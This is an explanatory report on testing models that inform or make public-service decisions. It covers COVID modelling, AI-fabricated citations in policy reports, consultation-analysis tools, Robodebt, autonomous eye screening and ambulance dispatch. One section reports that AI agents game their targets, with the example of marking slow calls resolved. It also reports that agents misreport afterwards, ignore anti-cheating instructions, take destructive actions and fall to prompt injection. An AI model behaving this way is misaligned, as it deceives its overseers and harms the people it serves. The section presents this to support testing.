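A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose analysts give an 80% chance that the average wait for an ambulance in a district will fall below 12 minutes within a year. They score 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. One forecast reveals little, but a ministry could record one for every district and quarter, and would have a useful average score long before it knew how many lives the stations had saved.

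### The Imperial College model of 2020

An epidemic model that used no AI went through most of these checks, some of them late. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published "Report 9", which used CovidSim, a program that simulates individual people and their contacts at home, school and work. The model suggested that up to half a million people in Britain could die if the country took no measures. According to the University of Cambridge, people have cited this work as one of the main reasons for the lockdown that soon followed, although Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* describes it as one of several pieces of modelling that informed the government.

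The group did not publish its code at once. Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, later ran a reworked version for Codecheck, a service that reruns the programs behind scientific papers. His results matched the values Ferguson had generated with the same version, and most were within 5% of those in Report 9. The CODECHECK (2020) certificate is dated 29 May, more than ten weeks after the report. Eglen did not review the epidemiology, so his check showed that the program produced the numbers, but not that the assumptions were right.

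*Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* compared CovidSim's predictions with what happened next. The model would have given a good forecast if the Imperial group had assumed a higher initial R0, the average number of people each infected person infects at the start. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than a good forecast made in advance, because the researchers chose that R0 after they knew the outcome.

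Wouter Edeling and colleagues carried out the sensitivity analysis, which Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021) summarises. The team narrowed CovidSim's 940 inputs down to the 19 that mattered most, then ran 3,000 simulations for each of two scenarios. In the stricter scenario, the program predicted about 9,500 deaths with its original inputs. The average across the varied runs was almost double that, and some unlikely combinations of inputs gave five to six times the number in Report 9. The relative uncertainty in the results was about three times that in the inputs. Even this range of results did not cover the actual deaths well, so uncertain inputs were not the only problem.

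Just three inputs caused half of the variation in the forecast: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before an infected person self-isolates, and the effectiveness of social distancing. Government policy can influence the last two, for instance through sick pay or clearer instructions, which a minister who treated the forecast as fixed would have overlooked.

None of these checks overturned the main conclusion that doing nothing would be disastrous, but the projected death tolls for particular strategies were much less reliable. The model was therefore better evidence for acting than for choosing between two similar sets of restrictions.

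Comparing several models can also delay advice. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), a member of the Imperial group complained that government advisers had delayed important estimates by waiting for comparable ones from several teams. Imperial published its first estimate of the share of infected people who die on 11 February 2020, but the advisers' joint statement did not include such estimates until after 1 March. The Inquiry statement gives a doubling time of about four days in mid-March. At that rate, an epidemic would grow more than twentyfold in the 19 days between those two dates. Advisers could avoid most of this delay by passing on the first estimate at once, clearly labelled as the work of one group, and revising it when others arrive.

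### The Aqua Book

The British government's own guidance on checking analysis is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), usually written "Aqua Book". The first edition appeared in 2015, after a review of government models. The current one adds advice on AI and on models that serve many purposes. It divides the work among four roles:

- The **commissioner** requests the analysis, explains the decision behind it, and later uses the results within their stated limits.
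- The **analyst** designs and carries out the work, tests it, and documents the data and assumptions.
- The **assurer** reviews those tests and adds others if necessary.
- The **approver** confirms that the checking was adequate.

One person may fill several roles on a small job, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people.

All analysis needs some assurance, in proportion to its risk and complexity. The Aqua Book lists ten factors to consider. One is how much harm an error could do to the department's work, finances or reputation, which resembles the rating of decision consequence. Another is how heavily the decision depends on the analysis, which resembles the rating of model influence. Others include the effect on the public, the novelty of the method and how long the analysis will stay in use. Analysis with many uses, such as the call-risk model, may need more checking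 than any single decision would justify.

At the start, the commissioner should, if possible, explain how different degrees of uncertainty would affect the decision and agree with the analyst on an acceptable margin of error. The analyst then looks for anything that could push the error beyond that margin, estimates its effect, and reports it with the results. If time runs out before the checks are sufficient, an assurance statement should record this and list the known limitations.

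For the ambulance stations, the commissioner might decide to keep a plan unless another site would reach at least 5% more critically ill patients in time. The analysts could then focus on the uncertainties that might change that decision. Without such a margin, they can only report a range and can't tell whether it matters to the decision.

The Aqua Book treats most AI models as black boxes, whose inner workings are hard to see or explain. It therefore puts more weight on the design of the analysis and on experts who check the outputs. Analysts should also consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour, and can set a "sunset date" after which nobody should use the model without a review.

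It sets no minimum accuracy, and much of it is advice that departments can decline if they explain why. Even good procedures can miss errors. Quality assurance at England's Department for Education did not catch an error in the school funding allocations for 2024–25, and the department then published an independent review of what had gone wrong.

### False references in policy reports

In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte gave Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a report on the system that automates penalties for welfare claimants. The report was an assurance review, meant to check the system against law and policy, but it contained references to academic papers that do not exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025).

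Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. With the department's consent, its team had used AI to analyse the system's code. Near the end, the team also used AI for what looked like minor publishing tasks: completing and formatting a source list and draft citations, and shortening a summary of a court case. Anyone rating these tasks would probably have called them low-risk, but their output went straight into the report's evidence.

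According to the letter, staff reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors but not all. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Emails from the department show that a welfare academic discovered the errors and contacted a journalist. Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another corrected version in February 2026, seven months after the original.

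Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025). This may be true, since the firm traced the known errors to citations and a summary. But a reader who finds one invented source has to check all the others before trusting the conclusions, and an invented court quotation is especially serious in a review of whether a system follows the law.

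Similar errors have appeared elsewhere. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford, mentions a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency in which, by one count, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated.

Checking references takes little work compared with the harm from such a failure. At five minutes each, one person could look up 492 footnotes in about 41 hours. This would establish only that the sources exist. For the references that support a main finding, somebody also has to read the source and confirm that it supports the finding.

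### Consult and the effect of seeing the answer first

A government can also test an AI tool before relying on it. Britain's Incubator for AI, a team inside government, built Consult to analyse replies to public consultations. The tool proposes a list of themes, officials edit the list, and the tool then assigns themes to each reply. The Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested how the tool assigns themes on a consultation about disability benefits, using 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses.

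The main measure was the F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, precision is 1 and recall is two-thirds, giving an F1 of 0.8. Consult had an average F1 of 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers averaged 0.710 against each other. The order of the most common themes matters more to a minister than exact counts, and only four of 140 themes moved by more than two places.

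Earlier tests gave similar scores. In *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) found a score of 0.76 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for a review of the water industry, where the score between people was 0.74.

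However, automation bias may have raised Consult's score in the disability benefits test, because reviewers saw its themes before choosing their own and took a median of 19 seconds per response. Comparing reviewers with each other doesn't solve this. When two people separately edit the same draft, their versions will often differ more from each other than from the draft. If each reviewer changed 27% of the tool's answers at random, only 53% would remain as the tool wrote them in both versions. Consult could therefore score higher than a second reviewer without being more accurate.

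Another reason to interpret this measure carefully is that Consult's score nearly doubled between two phases reported in an annex. On replies submitted through a campaign website, Consult scored only 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, with one reviewer, it scored 0.86. Changes to the themes between phases may explain part of the increase.

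A blind test, in which analysts work without seeing the tool's answers, avoids the problem. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar tool, built with the Alan Turing Institute. The tool's F1 score was 0.75 in a blind test and 0.93 when analysts corrected its answers. The two tests used different questions, so bias doesn't explain the whole gap, but 0.75 is the better guide to how well the tool works alone.

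In blind tests, the transport tool also found only about 75% of the themes people had identified. A missed theme can do more harm than a miscounted one, because the minister may never hear of it. The department sensibly still has people review the list of themes, and treats each theme's frequency as an estimate.

Neither evaluation could show whether the people who reply to a consultation resemble those the policy will affect. Emergency calls have the same problem, because the people who call may not resemble everyone the emergency affects.

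### Siting ambulance stations with the call-risk model

Suppose two districts are competing for one new ambulance station. They differ only in how many people fall critically ill and how often someone calls an ambulance for those people.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical emergencies a year | 200 | 240 |
| Share in which somebody calls | 90% | 60% |
| Critical calls | 180 | 144 |

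People in district B may drive to hospital because ambulances are slow, or may struggle to explain themselves in the local language. If the call-risk model is perfectly calibrated, its estimates will add up to 180 for district A and 144 for district B. The ministry will then build in A, even though B has more emergencies. More testing on calls cannot reveal this mistake, because the model's estimates are accurate for calls.

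Analysts can use hospital and death records to estimate the share of emergencies in each district that led to a call. They can list the people who went into intensive care straight from home or died suddenly at home, then check how many had an emergency call. Dividing the model's totals by this share gives 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200 for district A and 144 ÷ 0.6 = 240 for district B, which puts B first.

A sensitivity analysis shows that the ministry doesn't need to know the exact share who call in district B. If that share is s, B's true number of emergencies is 144 ÷ s, which exceeds 200 whenever s is below 72%. If 60% of a random sample of 150 such patients from B had called, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, small enough to conclude that the station should go to B.

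Other checks could easily miss the problem. A second team that reran the analysis would get the same misleading map, and so would a different model trained on the same calls. A useful rival model would estimate need from other data, such as residents' ages and rates of heart disease. The ministry can also test whether older data would have predicted how waiting times and deaths changed when earlier stations opened.

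If the ministry builds in A anyway, later data may seem to prove it right, because faster ambulances could encourage more people in A to call while people in B give up on a slow service. If the ministry plans several stations over several years, one remedy is to draw lots among equally needy districts to decide which goes first, and use those still waiting as a comparison group.

### The gap in the rules

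Few AI rules would require the ministry to do any of this. Its use of the model probably falls outside both Canada's directive and the EU's high-risk categories, which mostly concern decisions about individuals. The Government of Canada suggests that departments consider following the directive voluntarily for systems that support policy decisions. Some of its requirements, such as checking quality and reporting publicly, would work well for these systems. Its provision for challenging a decision would be harder to apply, since a map of stations contains no decision about an individual to appeal.

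One defence of this gap is that policy already faces political scrutiny. According to a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), scientific advisers should only advise, because elected politicians have to balance competing considerations. Parliament, the press and voters can then hold those politicians to account. Extra legal duties might also delay urgent advice.

But people can only scrutinise analysis they can see, and politicians do not always examine what they are given. During the pandemic, ministers often spoke of "following the science". BBC News reports that the inquiry's hearings exposed a flaw in this approach, because key advisers had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. South Africa's Cabinet approved the draft AI policy for public comment before anybody noticed the false citations, according to IT-Online. In both South Africa and Australia, outsiders found the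 errors because they could read the references.

The case for access seems stronger, and access need not require officials to approve every model. A rule could require departments to publish the data sources, assumptions and main tests behind a major decision, with exceptions for private records and national security. The Aqua Book already says departments should publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year, but it lets them leave out models for policies still under development, when outside criticism could help most. If the ministry published its map and the assumed share of callers before signing a building contract, a doctor in district B could point out that many of her sickest patients arrive by car.

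## Test a system that acts without human approval

If a dispatch centre lets the call-risk model send ambulances by itself, a wrong estimate takes effect within seconds, whereas a misleading map of ambulance stations can harm a patient only after officials and a minister have accepted it and a building contract has been agreed. Most of the evidence from assisted use no longer applies once the model acts alone, because that evidence measures how the model and its reviewers performed together.

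### What the reviewers were catching

Suppose a system is seriously wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. The share of all decisions that are wrong and still take effect is then:

error rate × (1 − share caught) = 1% × 0.2 = 0.2%

Without review, it is 1%. In a million decisions a year, the same software would cause 10,000 serious errors instead of 2,000.

A centre cannot work out this difference from its final decisions alone. A final error rate of 0.2% could come from a system that is wrong in 1% of cases with reviewers who catch 80% of the errors, or from a system that is wrong in 0.25% of cases with reviewers who catch 20%. Removing the reviewers would multiply the errors by five in the first case and by 1.25 in the second. To tell the two apart, the centre must save the system's output before anybody edits it.

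Reviewers also reveal errors by correcting them. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a paper on detecting eye disease, notes that autonomous systems increase access but lose this continual feedback. A centre can replace some of it by having experts check a random sample of decisions. If they check 1,000 a month and the rate of serious errors is 1%, they should find about ten. If the rate doubles, they should find about 20, which is usually a big enough increase to notice. The sample has to include callers who got no ambulance, because no crew would be there to report the error.

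### Robodebt: from a prompt for checking to an automatic debt

Robodebt was a scheme in which the Australian government claimed money back from welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. Its software compared two sets of records and applied a fixed arithmetic rule, without machine learning. The scheme is still a good lesson about evidence, because officials took a method that had only prompted staff to check a file and let it create debts.

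Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year it picked out about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies, where overpayment was most likely. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required employers to provide more specific payment records.

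Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. Recipients now had to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not respond or could not explain it, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights of the period under review and calculated a debt from the result.

The law, however, based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Averaging over the year gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those with no income, so the software could create a debt for someone who owed nothing.

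This rule had done little damage when officers checked each case, because a discrepancy only had to justify opening a file. Now it had to prove a debt. The officers had also worked on the most suspicious files, so their success rate was a poor guide to the hundreds of thousands that remained. The Commission thought the officers had probably already found most of the overpaid money.

In a 2015 pilot, only about 40% of recipients made contact, a clear warning that averaging would probably decide most cases. The department introduced the online system fully in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the early online version calculated and notified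 debts, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

Recipients could object, but the department treated silence as confirming the debt. Some people never got the letter because they had moved. A dispatch centre would make a similar mistake if it gave staff ten seconds to stop each automatic decision and counted every decision they didn't stop as approved.

More accurate software would not have solved everything, because government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. An institution therefore needs evidence that an automatic rule is lawful and that the software applies it correctly. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* lists some of the Commission's remedies, including giving people a clear path to review and publishing the rules so that independent experts can examine them. Publication may do more good than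 a right to review, which depends on people noticing the decision and having the means to contest it. Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that recent and planned reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

### The first autonomous diagnostic system

An American company, IDx, was much more careful about removing the human check. Its system, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. It decides whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist, and no doctor has to interpret the images first.

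*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested a system that detects diabetic retinopathy. In 2017, the trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten American primary care sites. Staff at the sites, who had never photographed eyes before, took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three specialist readers graded these images without seeing the system's answers.

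IDx paid for the trial, so the design had to keep the company away from the results. An outside firm locked the software before the first participant arrived, held the images and results, and did all the maintenance until the end. The researchers also fixed their acceptance criteria in advance, after discussing them with the FDA:

| Measure | Level the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
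|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Below 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system passed, but the interval for sensitivity includes values below 85%. The trial therefore showed convincingly that sensitivity was above 75% and only suggested that it was above 85%. Forty participants had no complete grading from the specialists. Even if the system had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the 75% minimum.

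The total also doesn't show which patients the system missed. It missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease but detected all 16 with the most advanced form. A system with the same sensitivity that missed those 16 would be much more dangerous.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in clinics partly to less experienced photographers and a stricter reference standard. The laboratory result greatly underestimated how many patients the system would miss in an ordinary clinic.

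Without a specialist's review, an institution may miss problems that the specialist would have noticed while looking for something else. The system did not flag six people with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 with other changes in the retina. It was not meant to find these conditions, but an eye doctor looking for diabetic damage might have noticed them. Before removing human approval, an institution should ask its reviewers what else they notice, because their job descriptions may not mention it.

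The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, and later autonomous eye systems have also gone through prospective trials. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that IDx-DR's maker ran at eight sites in 2023, with the FDA's input on the design, because it wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera. The new camera covered less of the retina and produced lower-contrast images, so the old results could not simply carry over. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a rival system, with more than 1,200 patients in total.

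Responsibility for a system's results can also shift to its maker. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for the system's results, and calls this arrangement exceptional. Liability gives the company a strong reason to find errors, but it isn't evidence that errors are rare.

### Extra evidence for automatic dispatch

A centre that wants the call-risk model to send ambulances without approval needs evidence beyond what an assisted pilot provides. The criteria below are invented examples.

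| Evidence | Test | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Rare failures | Run the model silently and trace every critical call | No dangerous failure in 2,995 critical calls |
| Unfamiliar input | Replay calls unlike the training data, such as a chemical leak, a silent line or a rare language | The model hands over at least 95% of them |
| Handing over | Time how long a dispatcher takes to pick up a call that the model passes on | Under ten seconds for 99% of calls, even at the busiest hour |
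| Limits on actions | Try to cancel an ambulance from the model's own account | The dispatch software blocks every attempt |
| Shutdown and reversal | Switch the model off without warning on randomly chosen shifts | Dispatchers take over within a minute and lose no calls |

A system hands over a case, or abstains, when it passes the case to a person instead of deciding it. How much this helps depends on which cases it hands over. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year with 10,000 serious errors, and hands over the 10% of cases where its confidence is lowest. If those cases contain 6,000 of the errors and people catch 80% of them, 1,200 remain. Adding the 4,000 errors in cases that nobody reviews gives 5,200, about half as many as with no review but more than the 2,000 with full review. The system could match full review only by handing over every error.

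A system can also be confidently wrong about something it has never encountered, so its own confidence estimate should not be the only trigger for handing a case to a person. IDx-DR has a separate program that checks the quality of the photographs before the diagnostic program uses them. In the trial, 33 people got no diagnosis because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. The clinics would have detected 88% of the people with the disease if they had sent all 33 to a specialist, and 83% if they had sent them all home. A dispatch centre could likewise send calls straight to a dispatcher when the line is bad or the caller speaks a language the model was not trained on.

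Handovers may also fall mostly on one group of patients. In the eye trial, 48% of the participants whose results the researchers could not analyse had clouded or ungradable lenses, compared with 10% of the rest. A centre should check whether callers with strong accents, for example, wait longer because the model hands them over more often.

Limits on actions protect against faults that nobody predicted. The call-risk model flags 1,160 calls a month, or fewer than two an hour. The dispatch software could let the model send at most eight ambulances an hour, and the software could pass any further flags to a dispatcher. If a fault made the model flag every call, about 14 an hour, the limit would take effect after roughly 35 minutes. It would also take effect after a train crash, so the extra calls must go to a person instead of waiting in a queue.

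Reversal is harder to test because some effects are permanent. A dispatcher can call back an ambulance but cannot restore the minutes another patient lost while it was away. The centre can at least store the input, model version and action for every decision, then practise finding everyone a known fault has affected. Dispatchers also need regular shifts without the model, or they may lose the ability to take over when it fails.

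### Agents that depart from their instructions

If the supplier rebuilds the call-risk model as an AI agent based on a language model, the centre needs to know how often the agent breaks rules or takes shortcuts to reach its target, as well as how accurate it is. For example, an agent told to keep response times short could do so by marking slow calls as resolved.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. The table also uses Gray Swan results reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

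| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |

Models from the same company differ almost as much as models from different companies. A centre that tested an agent built on Gemini 4 Neon would know very little about the same agent on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan explains that models often learn to cheat in training, when they are rewarded for passing a check without doing the task. Since each model is trained separately, a supplier that replaces the underlying model has to repeat the tests, even if the new model is more capable.

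A model that does well on tests for one kind of misbehaviour may not do well on tests for another. The OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated least, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent processes. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. An agent that processes text messages from the public needs to be tested for both problems.

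Small differences between models in the tracker may be due to chance. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The scenarios deliberately include opportunities to cheat, so the rates do not apply to every task an agent performs. But TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. An agent with 100 independent opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once if its rate is 0.8%, and a 98% chance if its rate is 4.1%.

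Asking the agent what it did is a poor check. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes cyber tests of five leading models by Britain's AI Security Institute. All five took banned shortcuts, and when asked afterwards, they said that doing so was wrong less than half the time. The institute acknowledges that its automated monitor can miss cases, so the true rates of cheating may be higher than it measured.

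Written prohibitions are not enough either. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while they mention it in their reasoning. The dispatch software should therefore block forbidden actions itself. User complaints suggest which actions to block first and give testers many things to try. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which 17.2% involve destructive actions and 3.4% describe severe or irreversible harm. Nobody has verified these complaints, and they cannot show how often agents misbehave because the number of uneventful tasks is unknown.

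### Legal limits on fully automated decisions

In the EU, automatic dispatch may be illegal even if the system performs well in tests. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Decisions that use health data face stricter conditions.

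The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only prepared decisions that the banks then made. The law firm Michalsons reports that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. Although a bank employee might look at the score first, the score determined the outcome "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

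The court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody complains, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. Where an exception allows an automated decision, people must have safeguards such as the right to give their view and contest the outcome.

Automatic dispatch would almost certainly have a significant effect on a caller who gets no ambulance. Asking for consent is as impractical here as in a real-world test, so a public service would probably need a specific law to authorise the system. All callers also need a way to exercise their right to contest a decision within seconds, such as asking for a human dispatcher.

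The judgment may also matter when a model ranks callers in a surge. Dispatchers with less than a minute to decide would draw strongly on the model's estimate, so a court could find that the supplier was making the decision. This is uncertain because the judgment concerned contracts, not emergency services. Its test resembles the American test of whether a model's output is a principal basis for the decision, so the same counts of overrides would be useful evidence.

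Article 22 sets no minimum accuracy, so complying with it does not make a system safe. Article 22 and Canada's rule that a human must make the final decision at the upper impact levels can also keep a person in a process that would work better without one.

### When requiring approval costs accuracy

Reviewers catch errors, but they also change correct decisions into wrong ones. In the example of a million decisions, they prevent 8,000 of the system's 10,000 serious errors. If they wrongly change more than about 0.8% of the 990,000 correct decisions, they cause more errors than they prevent. This is a realistic concern, since experiments have found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone.

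Requiring human approval can also keep people from getting help at all. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists using one common examination method detected between 33% and 73% of eye disease cases. If half of 100 people with the eye disease saw a specialist who detected 73% of cases, the specialist would find about 37. An autonomous system with 87% sensitivity that reached 80 of the 100 at their family doctor's office would find about 70. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, an autonomous system raised the share who completed screening to 100%, which suggests that such a gain in access is possible.

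If the system alone leads to less harm than the assisted process, including harm from the delay that approval causes, then requiring approval for every decision causes patients to lose their sight or die.

However, average error rates don't show whether a system keeps repeating the same mistake. One dispatcher's mistaken habit affects only some of the calls, but a model repeats its mistake on every similar call until somebody notices. Robodebt repeated its mistake in the same way with people who had worked for only part of the year. A system with a slightly lower error rate than the assisted process may still be a bad replacement if nobody would discover a new fault for months. The case for autonomy is strongest for a narrow task where errors are discovered quickly. Eye screening comes fairly close because a specialist examines everyone the system refers, but nobody routinely examines the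 people it clears, so somebody has to recheck a sample of them.

A dispatch centre could let the model make only some decisions without approval. For example, the model could send an ambulance at once when the estimated risk is above 25%, and leave all other calls to dispatchers. In a month, it would send about 247 ambulances, 100 of them to critically ill patients. The model could never refuse anyone an ambulance, so the centre would mainly need evidence about the 147 unnecessary trips and the patients who wait longer because of them. The centre would also have to check that dispatchers stay just as alert to the 100 critical calls that the model leaves to them.

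## Test a system for emergency triage and decide what may be used in a crisis

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A dispatcher who has less than a minute to rank callers in a surge may catch few of the call-risk model's mistakes, so the centre needs nearly as much evidence as it would for automatic dispatch. In a crisis, the centre may have to decide whether to use the model before that evidence exists.

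### How time pressure raises the standard

Suppose the centre accepts dangerous failures getting past its dispatchers in at most 0.2% of critical calls. If dispatchers have ten minutes for each decision, they might catch 80% of the model's dangerous failures. The model could then fail dangerously in up to 1% of critical calls, and the centre could show that it stays within this limit by testing 299 critical calls without a failure. If dispatchers have only 30 seconds, they might catch just 10%, so the model's failure rate would have to stay below about 0.22%. Showing that takes 1,347 critical calls without a failure. At 200 critical calls a month, the test would take nearly seven months instead of six weeks. The centre can measure how many failures its own dispatchers catch by repeating its test of automation bias with several time limits.

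American device law follows similar reasoning. Guidance from the FDA (2026) explains when decision-support software for health professionals is not regulated as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals (Criterion 1). It must work with ordinary medical information (Criterion 2), support a professional's judgement without replacing it (Criterion 3), and let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation (Criterion 4). Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails Criterion 4, because the professional probably won't have time for that review.

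The time frame can therefore change the regulatory status of otherwise identical software. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it. The agency makes the same distinction between a program that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain and one that does so for acute back pain after an injury.

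The call-risk model also predicts 24 hours ahead, so the FDA would probably regulate it as a device when it ranks callers, but might not when a hospital uses the same estimates for staffing. The FDA's slides for a March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), list administrative support for a health care facility among the functions that the law excludes from the definition of a device.

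The FDA's 2022 guidance dealt with time-critical decisions under Criterion 3, but the revised guidance moves that limit to Criterion 4. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is unchanged and that the agency still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. The National Law Review found a leftover sentence that still applies the limit under Criterion 3, possibly by oversight. The FDA now tolerates a failure on Criterion 3 if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Because of the move, software for time-critical decisions fails Criterion 4 and can't benefit from this.

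A program's prediction window is only a rough guide to how much time its user has to check the prediction. A doctor may have an hour to consider a 24-hour risk, but only two minutes at the end of an appointment to discuss a ten-year risk. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that physicians routinely make urgent decisions, and that the FDA cites only one article, from aeronautics in 2004, to support its concern about automation bias.

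### Two randomised trials in dispatch centres

Trials in Copenhagen and Sweden suggest that the FDA is right to treat hurried review as a weak check. On average, though, the dispatchers in these trials would have done better by following the model more often rather than less often.

In Copenhagen, alerts about cardiac arrests did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition, even though the model was more sensitive than they were. The alert appeared conspicuously on the dispatcher's main screen after 1.39 minutes on average, about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest themselves. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that acting on every alert would have identified 54 more arrests across the two groups, but would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each additional arrest.

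The trial leaves open the possibility that alerts help. Blomberg and colleagues chose its size to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so a ten-point improvement was impossible. The trial's counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven.

In the Swedish trial of callers waiting for an ambulance, dispatchers who saw the model's choice followed it in 80.9% of cases. Spangler and colleagues estimate that always following it would have raised the dispatchers' rate of correct choices from 68.3% to 72.2%, so their overrides did more harm than good. The screen also showed the model's confidence. The model picked the sickest patient in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, but dispatchers followed it about equally often in both. A centre should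 not assume that staff will learn when to override the model by seeing its confidence.

The Swedish trial also offers practical lessons for a centre that plans its own:

- **Consent.** An ethics board let the researchers mail information to patients afterwards and remove anyone who objected. This cost them 17% of the remaining comparisons, but nobody had to read a form during an emergency.
- **Randomisation.** Some dispatchers may have repeated a comparison when the computer did not show them the model's choice. Randomising whole shifts would make this harder.
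- **Updates.** The researchers retrained the model twice, once because they suspected that it was getting worse. The result therefore describes a maintained model, and a centre that never retrains its own can't rely on it.

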